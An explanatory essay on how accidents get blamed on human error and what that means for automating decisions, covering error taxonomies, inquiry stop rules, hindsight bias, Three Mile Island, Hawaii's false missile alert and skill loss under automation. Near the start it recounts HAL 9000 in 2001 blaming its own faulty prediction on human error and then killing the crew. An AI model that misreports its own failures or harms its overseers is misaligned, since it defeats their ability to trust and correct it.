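# Blaming human error when automated systems fail, and the case for human control of lethal and strategic decisions

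## Human error, automation and who decides

Human error is the usual explanation for accidents in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other fields where people run dangerous or complicated machinery. A common argument for automation is that if human error causes most failures, machines should take over more of the decisions. People now apply this argument to choosing targets in war and responding to a warning of nuclear attack, where a wrong decision may be impossible to undo.

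In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter, predicts that a unit in the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The astronaut David Bowman brings the unit inside, and it passes every test. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made an error. When Bowman asks HAL to account for the discrepancy, HAL replies that it "can only be attributable to human error", according to the transcript in Shmoop's *2001*, a study guide to the film. HAL later kills everyone aboard except Bowman.

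HAL's reply raises two questions about real machines. What do people overlook when they blame human error for an automated system's failure? And what happens if they respond by handing more decisions to machines?

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines a human error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, that departed from an accepted standard and that led to an undesirable outcome. The last condition is odd, because it means that a driver who fails to notice a red light has made an error if they hit a cyclist but not if the crossing is empty. A human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or the task required. The condition does match how people use the term, though, since they mostly look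 for an error after something has gone wrong.

The standard classification of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. His short article for doctors, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), lists slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure as the main kinds of unsafe act. A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, by the Irish regulator HSA, gives the example of moving a switch up rather than down. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to indicate at a road junction. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do but the plan is wrong, as when a cook gives a dish its usual forty minutes in a new and hotter oven. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as speeding to get to work on time. HSE describes violations as rarely malicious, usually well meant, and often a response to badly designed equipment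 or unworkable rules.

Training does little to prevent slips and lapses, because they happen in tasks people know so well that they no longer pay attention to them. Better design helps more. Training does help prevent mistakes if it covers the situation the person will face.

In practice, the categories are hard to tell apart. HSE describes an operator who knew that a certain tank took about half an hour to fill. Someone had widened the inlet pipe without telling him, so when the high-level alarms sounded, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon. It overflowed. Ignoring alarms looks reckless to an outsider, but given what he knew, the operator was applying a rule that had always worked.

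### Latent conditions

In another HSE case, a driver was filling a road tanker with flammable liquid when a telephone rang nearby. He ignored it for about five minutes, then closed the valves and went to answer it. When he came back, he drove off with the hose still attached. The pipework broke and about a tonne of liquid escaped. The driver had the kind of lapse that experienced people have, but the installation had also long lacked any device to stop a tanker from leaving while connected.

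Reason calls the driver's part an active failure, an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system. Here that person is the operator, meaning whoever runs or monitors a system, or approves its output, at the moment of use. The missing device is a latent condition, a weakness in design, staffing, data or rules that exists before an accident and makes an operator's error more likely or more harmful. Designers, managers and the people who write procedures create latent conditions, though Reason points out that their decisions need not have been foolish. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors, while others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave gaps in the defences that should catch errors.

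Reason pictures the combination as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, and its holes open, close and move about. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and sank, killing 189 people. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes an overworked and undermanned crew under strong pressure from managers to keep to the schedule. HSE adds that the company had no effective system for reporting whether the doors were shut.

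Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001* gives HAL's breakdown a similar cause. HAL's general task was to relay information accurately, but it was ordered to hide the true purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts, and it could not do both. HAL was right that people were to blame, but those people were officials on Earth, not the men on board.

Changing a latent condition can remove an error without replacing the person. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the Boeing B-17, a bomber with an unusual number of crash landings. Its pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps, and the two controls had identical switches, side by side. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one lever and a wedge on the other. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, reports that such errors virtually disappeared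 after this and similar work. Anyone who counted causes before the change would have blamed those crashes on the pilots.

Some operators are still at fault. Reason accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious, and he cites a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90 per cent of quality lapses were blameless. But an inquiry that stops at the operator by habit leaves the defect in place. It also makes the operator what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

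### Degrees of automation

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed their "levels of automation" in 1978 to counter the idea that a task is either automated or not, and never intended them as a guide to design. Their scale has ten levels, but four degrees are enough to follow most of the debate about who decides.

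| Degree | What the person does | Everyday example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advises | Decides and acts | A navigation app suggests three routes | Human in the loop |
| Machine acts on approval | Agrees or refuses | A phone installs an update after its owner taps "yes" | Human in the loop |
| Machine acts unless stopped | Watches and can intervene | Cruise control holds a speed until the driver brakes | Human on the loop |
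| Machine acts alone | Finds out afterwards, if at all | An airbag inflates | Human out of the loop |

The names in the last column are not always used in the same way. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), write that "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, and that policymakers took up "on the loop" to move people further from the system. Now, a person is usually said to be in the loop only if the machine has to wait for their answer, and on the loop if they can only halt it. Leins and Kaspersen also object that many systems work too fast for anyone to challenge them. When a system is that fast, a person who is formally on the loop is in practice out of it.

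The degrees also show only who has the final say, not whether that person has enough knowledge and time to use it. Campaigners and diplomats raise that question when they call for "meaningful human control" of weapons.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, places such tools for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5 of the ten-level scale. At level 2 the computer suggests many ways of doing a task. By level 4 it recommends one, and at level 5 it carries that one out once a person approves. The controller therefore formally makes the decision whether choosing among a dozen options or clicking "accept" on a single one.

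A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. Their wrong answers can read as fluently as their right ones. On its own, a model only produces text, so an officer who asks it to summarise the night's reports is using it as decision support. Once engineers connect it to other software, its text can become a command, and the model may work at any of the four degrees.

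### The argument from human error

The argument for handing decisions to automated systems is that most failures are human errors, and people can't err in decisions they don't make, so fewer human decisions will mean fewer failures.

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note in a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, that human error is implicated in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and that planners have used the figure to justify a future with few pilots or none. Their example is Uber, which observed while planning an air taxi service that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, and concluded that operators would want "full autonomy as quickly as possible". Read and colleagues find figures of 50 to 90 per cent across industries, and a much-repeated 94 per cent for road crashes, used in the same way. In April 2026 the technology writer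 Om Malik traced a string of leaks, outages and break-ins at software companies to human lapses and called human error a more present danger than AI. He did not propose removing people, but anyone proposing that will start from a similar comparison.

The argument is partly right. The tanker depot needed an automatic device that would work even if the driver forgot. Reason credits engineered safeguards with making many dangerous technologies largely proof against any single failure. But the claim that people cause most failures supports removing them only if the count of errors is sound, the machine adds no failures of its own, and the people it replaces were not also preventing accidents.

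Data from nuclear power show that the share of failures attributed to human error depends heavily on which people are counted. Reason (1990) reports an industry analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, with 387 root causes. The analysts attributed 52 per cent of the causes to "human performance problems", 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing. Since people also design and manufacture, Reason concludes that at least 92 per cent of the causes were man-made, but that operators initiated only about 8 per cent. He does not show how he reached the 8 per cent, but failure to follow procedures made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems, which also comes to about 8 per cent of all causes. Deficient procedures or documentation made up a much larger share of those problems, at 43 per cent. The human share of all causes is therefore 92, 52 or 8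 per cent, depending on who is included, and someone arguing for replacing the operators can cite only the 8 per cent. These are old figures from one industry, and the operators' share may well be higher in a cockpit. Modern figures are still ambiguous. HSE's estimate that up to 80 per cent of accidents are attributable "at least in part" to people covers everyone from the designer to the demolition crew.

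A count taken from accidents alone also does not show how often people do the same things without harm. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4 per cent kept fully to the published height and course for their arrival procedure. The reasons are unclear, and some crews may have been avoiding storms. An investigator who found such a deviation in the record of a crashed flight might call it an error, but most of the flights that landed safely deviated too.

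The hardest of the three assumptions to defend is that a machine adds no failures of its own. In 1994 a control system at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven gave a false reading of the state of a valve. Operators who had no overview of the process kept the unit running while flammable liquid flowed into a vessel with a closed outlet, and the explosion and fires injured 26 people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, make the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". People still write the software, choose the data and set the threshold for an alarm. Those decisions matter more when a machine takes over from an operator, and an error in one of them is a latent condition in every copy of the system. Malik concedes that a person's mistake is usually local, while an AI model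 that has learned something wrong can repeat it everywhere it is used. A machine may still reduce errors overall, but showing this requires comparing the errors it adds with the errors it removes.

Accident statistics don't count the accidents that operators prevent. Reason borrows the phrase "a dynamic non-event" to describe reliability. People keep a system safe by making constant small adjustments, which nobody notices because nothing happens. Holbrook (2019) tries to quantify this in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. Airlines worldwide made 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. But an expert working group had found that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights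 over the same decade.

The two totals measure different things, since most malfunctions are minor and would not have brought the aircraft down, but they allow a rough break-even calculation. A generous assumption is that removing the pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents. Replacing them with automation would still have caused more accidents than it prevented if more than about one in 157,000 of those malfunctions had then ended in a crash. Nobody knows the real proportion. Airlines and regulators study accidents closely but rarely collect data on flights where a crew corrected a problem.

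## How an inquiry comes to conclude that a person erred

An accident investigator starts from the damage and works backwards. For example, an aircraft might have crashed because cargo in its hold caught fire, and the cargo might have caught fire because somebody packed it wrongly, but that person also had reasons for packing it that way. The chain of causes has no natural end, so the investigator has to choose where to stop. That choice largely determines whether the blame falls on a person, a machine or a company.

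### Where the search stops

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, called the basis for this choice a "stop rule". In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), he argued that investigators stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach an event familiar enough to pass for an explanation, or when they reach one that they know how to fix. An operator's mistake usually meets the last two conditions, because everybody knows that people forget things and an employer can always retrain or dismiss someone. So the "root cause" is typically an error by a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same tendency to end the search at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

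The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 shows how much an inquiry's conclusion depends on how far back it traces the causes. In May 1996 the aircraft crashed shortly after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. Oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks, had caught fire in the forward hold. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had sent them for loading without safety caps on their firing pins. The editor of *Aviation Week* looked no further than this omission, which he called wilful negligence, and supported the prosecutors who brought charges.

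Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, points out in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that the mechanics' work card required a cap on any generator that had not been "expended". The mechanics were removing generators because they had "expired", which meant only that they were too old, and most of these could still fire. Many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working from English instructions, and the Miami hangar had no caps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, looked further back for causes. It faulted ValuJet for supervising its contractor poorly and the aviation regulator for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

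An accident has many true causes, and investigators choose which to put first. Rasmussen observed that the choice depends on their job, so a supervisor, a designer and a judge can each settle on a different cause in the same chain of events. Dekker's conclusion that investigators construct causes rather than find them goes too far. The missing caps contributed to the fire whoever writes the report, and an investigator who left them out would be wrong. If the aim is to prevent the next accident, it is useful to ask what another mechanic would have done on the same shift. Replacing the mechanic would have changed very little, because there were no caps in the building.

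Some inquiries attribute an accident to "complacency" or "loss of situation awareness," terms that Dekker argues only repeat the verdict of human error in more technical language. An investigator who writes that a pilot lost situation awareness has established that the pilot missed something that later proved important, but not why the pilot missed it.

### Judging an act by its outcome

Investigators also know the outcome, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in experiments he published in 1975, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

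In the first experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read the passage without an ending. The experimenters told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

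Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events, which gave him 24 comparisons. The estimate went up in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He describes this as roughly a doubling of perceived likelihood, though strictly it was the odds that doubled.

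The ending also changed which facts students considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one version, students rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 on a seven-point scale if they were given no ending, and at 5.78 if they thought the British had won. Similarly, investigators who know how an accident ended could focus on one alarm and conclude that the operator ignored it, even though it was one of dozens at the time.

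Fischhoff also tested whether people could ignore an ending they knew. He gave 80 statistics students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates still exceeded those of the uninformed students by 9.2 points on average, nearly the full effect. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. This last task resembles that of an investigator, who has to judge what an operator could have foreseen from what the operator knew.

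FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations in the second experiment. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Pinto (2024), the other failure, also looked for a link with depressive symptoms and reported the main result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may not be independent. Evidence for hindsight bias also comes from studies with other designs. A meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues (2004) put the average effect at 0.39 standard deviations. The bias is probably real but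 moderate, and its size in any particular inquiry is hard to know.

An experiment with doctors comes closer to the way people judge operators. Caplan, Posner and Cheney, in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), asked 112 anaesthetists to review the care in cases where a patient had come to harm. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed temporary harm to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

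### Starting from the error

The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones tried to explain why pilots made errors. In 1947, at the US Army Air Forces' medical laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio, they analysed 460 accounts of errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls. They gathered the accounts through interviews and written reports (Walsh, 2022, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*). Pilots had worked the wrong control, set one badly, forgotten one or been unable to reach one in time. Fitts and Jones concluded that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their skill or experience, and that designing and placing the controls to suit people would prevent a substantial number of accidents.

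Half of the errors consisted of operating the wrong control, according to a newspaper report headlined *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, which appears to describe the same study.

In a companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) collected 270 errors in reading instruments by asking pilots to describe in detail a mistake that they had made or watched someone else make. Pilots at every level of experience made these mistakes, which is evidence against blaming careless pilots. The mistakes clustered around particular instruments. In 36 cases, or 13 per cent, a pilot had misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Its dial had more than one pointer, and the pilot had to combine their readings.

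Pilots volunteered the stories anonymously, and nobody counted the flights on which they read the altimeter correctly, so the studies show what kinds of error occurred but not how often. They also do not show that all pilots were equally prone to error. Fitts and Jones thought that proper design could eliminate most of the reading errors, but only after a great deal more research.

Alphonse Chapanis had better evidence in his wartime work on the B-17's identical wheel and flap switches, because he could compare aircraft. Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, recounts that pilots of the P-47 and B-25, like those of the B-17, retracted their wheels by mistake after landing, but crews of the C-47 transport never did. The C-47's two controls were not next to each other and worked quite differently. This difference in cockpit design explained the pattern, which differences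 among the pilots could not easily explain. Roscoe relies largely on memory and correspondence, though, and gives no crash counts.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

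A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. Another instrument showed the water level rising in one part of the system. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling that part, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. About half of the reactor core melted.

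President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's report, published that October, identified inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. An inquiry following Rasmussen's stop rule could have ended with that finding and recommended more training.

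The commission then asked why trained people had turned down the cooling in a reactor that was losing water. It found poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. It also found that operators had made the same mistake in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve had also stuck open. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that the mistake could be very serious in other circumstances. He urged them to send operators clear instructions, but the company sent no new ones.

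The strongest evidence in the case comes from the Davis-Besse plant, where different operators had misread the same situation in the same way. The explanation could not lie only with the people on duty in Pennsylvania. The commission therefore aimed many of its recommendations at the utility, the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that was supposed to make sure the industry learned from such events.

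### The "wrong button" in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency management agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones. That day, Governor David Ige said an employee had pushed the wrong button during a shift change. On that account, the error was a slip, and the obvious fix was a clearer menu.

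The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the national alerting system, gave a different account in its April 2018 report. The night-shift supervisor had started an unannounced drill just as the day shift was taking over. The day-shift supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing staff, and so was not in place to supervise the incoming officers. The night supervisor then played a recorded message that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack.

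One officer said that he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He chose the live alert from the menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. A clearer menu would not have stopped him, because he meant to send a live alert and his error was to believe that missiles were coming. A rule requiring a second person to confirm the alert probably would have stopped him, but the software let one person warn the whole state. The agency also had no prepared procedure for withdrawing a false alarm, which helps to explain the 38-minute delay.

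This does not clear the officer, whose colleagues heard the same message and understood that it was an exercise. The state's inquiry found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before and that his performance had worried people at the agency for years. The state dismissed him, but his record also counts against the managers who knew about it and left him able to send an alert alone.

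### Where the 94 per cent comes from

The figure of 94 per cent for US road crashes comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, a short statistical summary that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published in 2015. Investigators had examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They included a crash only if it happened between six in the morning and midnight, emergency medical services responded, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. NHTSA weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes.

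For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting across the centre line. They then assigned one "critical reason" for that event. NHTSA defines this as the immediate reason, which is often the last failure in the chain that led to the crash. The investigators assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in 2 per cent, and the reason was unknown in the rest.

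The coding instructions thus contained their own stop rule. If a driver looks down at a touchscreen and runs into a queue at a badly placed junction, the last failure is the driver's inattention. Each crash gets only one critical reason, so the junction and the touchscreen cannot also count. Santokh Singh, who wrote the summary, said that the critical reason should not be taken as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

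People promoting automated cars mostly left the caveat out. In 2017 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, issued guidance on automated driving, *A Vision for Safety*. In its opening letter, Elaine Chao, then transportation secretary, called human error the major factor in 94 per cent of fatal crashes and suggested that automated driving would address the root cause. But the figure came from a sample of mostly non-fatal crashes, and it referred to the last failure before a crash, not the root cause.

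In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, called on the department to stop using the 94 per cent figure. She said it was misleading and relieved everyone except the driver of responsibility for safety. Later that month, the department published a national strategy based on the "safe system" approach, which holds that people will make mistakes and that road builders and carmakers should keep those mistakes from killing anyone. The figure still appears in arguments for automated cars and on injury lawyers' websites.

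Even if the figure were a sound count of drivers' errors, it would not show how many crashes automation could prevent. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, used the same survey to estimate that automation that eliminated perception errors, drowsiness and drunkenness would prevent only about a third of the crashes. To avoid most of the others, the cars would also have to drive more slowly and leave bigger gaps than people choose to.

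A better argument for automation compares how often people and machines crash per mile in similar conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made this comparison in 2025 over 56.7 million miles and found that its taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. This result is much stronger evidence than the 94 per cent figure, and it does not depend on anyone's judgement of what caused a crash.

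### A rising share of fewer errors

The percentage of accidents attributed to human error can also mislead because it depends on how many accidents have other causes. Suppose a railway has 100 serious failures a year, half technical and half due to staff. It then installs automation that nearly eliminates the technical failures and also helps staff avoid mistakes, while traffic stays the same.

| | Before | After |
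|---|---|---|
| Technical failures | 50 | 5 |
| Human errors | 50 | 20 |
| All failures | 100 | 25 |
| Human share | 50% | 80% |

Human errors have fallen by 60 per cent, yet their share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the staff had become the railway's main problem and that it should automate their jobs too. Similarly, as brakes and tyres become more reliable, investigators will attribute a larger share of road crashes to drivers.

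The railway might still be right to automate further, but the shares don't show whether it is. The automation may have caused some of the remaining 20 errors, for example through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

### When the driver is the best explanation

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. According to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026), the driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

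The investigators' preliminary findings point to the driver. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), dated 15 July, confirms that he had engaged the software, but data from the car indicated that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was going more than 70 miles per hour when it crashed, and the speed limit was 30. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

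The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose the speed, but they do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports the driver's account that he turned the software on while changing the music and then "passed out". Authorities found no alcohol in his blood, and nobody touched the brake in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July. If he did lose consciousness, he may not deserve blame for the crash, even though his foot on the pedal caused it.

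The woman's family is suing both the driver and Tesla, claiming that the car's automation failed to detect the end of the road and stop (TTNews, 2026). It is fair to ask whether a car should accept full throttle on a short street that ends at a junction, but the accelerator is one way a driver can overrule the software when it is wrong. A car that refused the driver's command in Katy might also refuse a command that a driver needed to give.

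One crash is also limited evidence about the software in general. The NTSB is investigating a single collision, while NHTSA is investigating much more broadly how the system behaves in fog and other poor visibility. AP reports that the NHTSA inquiry could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

An earlier Tesla crash followed a similar course. In April 2021 a car hit a tree near Houston, Texas, and burned, killing two men. Local police announced that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB examined the steering wheel and the car's data recorder and found that both front seats had been occupied. Its final report attributed the crash to the driver's speed and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and sedating medicines. The first explanation for an accident may wrongly blame either the machine or the person.

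### Just culture

The *Aviation Week* editor argued in the ValuJet case that people need some fear of prosecution. His objection applies more widely. If every error has a cause in the system, nobody is ever answerable for doing a job badly. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two prominent advocates of system-based safety in American hospitals, made a milder version of the argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Hospitals had installed hand gel, trained their staff and explained the risk of infection, but many doctors still did not clean their hands. Wachter and Pronovost thought that once a hospital had taken these steps, it should penalise those who repeatedly ignored the hand-cleaning rule.

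Dekker replies that the threat of punishment makes organisations less safe because it teaches operators to avoid getting caught, so they stop reporting their mistakes and hide how they really work. Managers then learn about a hazard only when it causes an accident. The Davis-Besse warning was useful because somebody had described an operator's mistake in detail before it did serious damage.

His stronger claim, that an organisation cannot both punish people and learn from them, is harder to accept. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it promptly, but not for a deliberate violation or a crime. Pilots have kept reporting in large numbers, even though some acts remain punishable.

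Safety specialists call this kind of compromise a "just culture". European aviation law defines it as a culture that does not punish people for acts in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. To draw the line, investigators often use the substitution test, which James Reason recommended. They ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. The Three Mile Island operators do well on this test because others had already done the same thing. The officer in Hawaii does worse because his colleagues understood the message. SHP, a trade magazine for safety managers, says investigators should also establish whether an act was intentional and which conditions influenced it.

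In *Just Culture*, Dekker argues that somebody has to decide whether an act was grossly negligent, because investigators cannot find "gross negligence" in the act itself. The person deciding usually knows how badly things turned out. The anaesthetists in Caplan's experiment were experts judging colleagues' work, and the severity of the harm still changed their verdicts. Dekker therefore puts less weight on where the line for gross negligence falls than on who draws it, and wants people who understand the operator's work to help decide.

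## How automation causes the errors its operators are blamed for

If an operator was supervising an automated system, the result of the substitution test depends partly on what the automation left them to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this remaining work is often harder than the job it replaced.

Her reasoning starts with an engineer who considers operators unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the engineer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation removes the easy, frequent tasks that gave them the practice and up-to-date knowledge they need for the hard ones. When they then get a hard task wrong, the mistake looks like more evidence that people are unreliable.

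Bainbridge drew mainly on other people's studies of process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She ran no experiments herself, but later experiments and accident inquiries make it possible to check her argument step by step.

### Watching for rare failures

The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a person's ability to notice rare signals while monitoring. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes. He sat volunteers in front of a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second. About 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. They got only slightly worse over the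 rest of the two-hour watch.

Bainbridge concluded from such studies that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That overstates Mackworth's result, since his volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they could expect another jump within minutes, whereas a pilot may go for years without seeing a serious autopilot failure.

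An alarm can monitor the system in place of an operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. One traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In January 2021 the automatic throttle on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737 climbing out of Jakarta, reduced power on one engine but not the other. The autopilot kept correcting for the imbalance. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the crew did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Then the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft went into a dive, killing all 62 people aboard. Almost forty years earlier, Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

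### Skills that fade or never form

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge warned that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. The expert must also take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

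Some recent evidence of this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the AI arrived, and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

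Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of supervisors would lack the experience of controlling plants manually, from which the supervisors of her day had learned their skills. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested a version of this concern in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI system's work. The experiment covered a single short session, so it does not show whether the assisted group would have caught up.

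### Losing track of the mode

In many automated systems, the same control does different things in different modes. An operator who is mistaken about the mode can do something that would have been correct in another one. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A presentation by SA Technologies, a human-factors consultancy, lists a mode error as a possible cause. On this account, the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33", but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as hundreds of feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast as the crew intended.

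The two modes shared a knob and a display window. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of a descent rate, so that 3,300 no longer looked like 3.3. Like the rubber wheel that Chapanis put on the B-17's lever, the change helped pilots tell apart two things they had been confusing.

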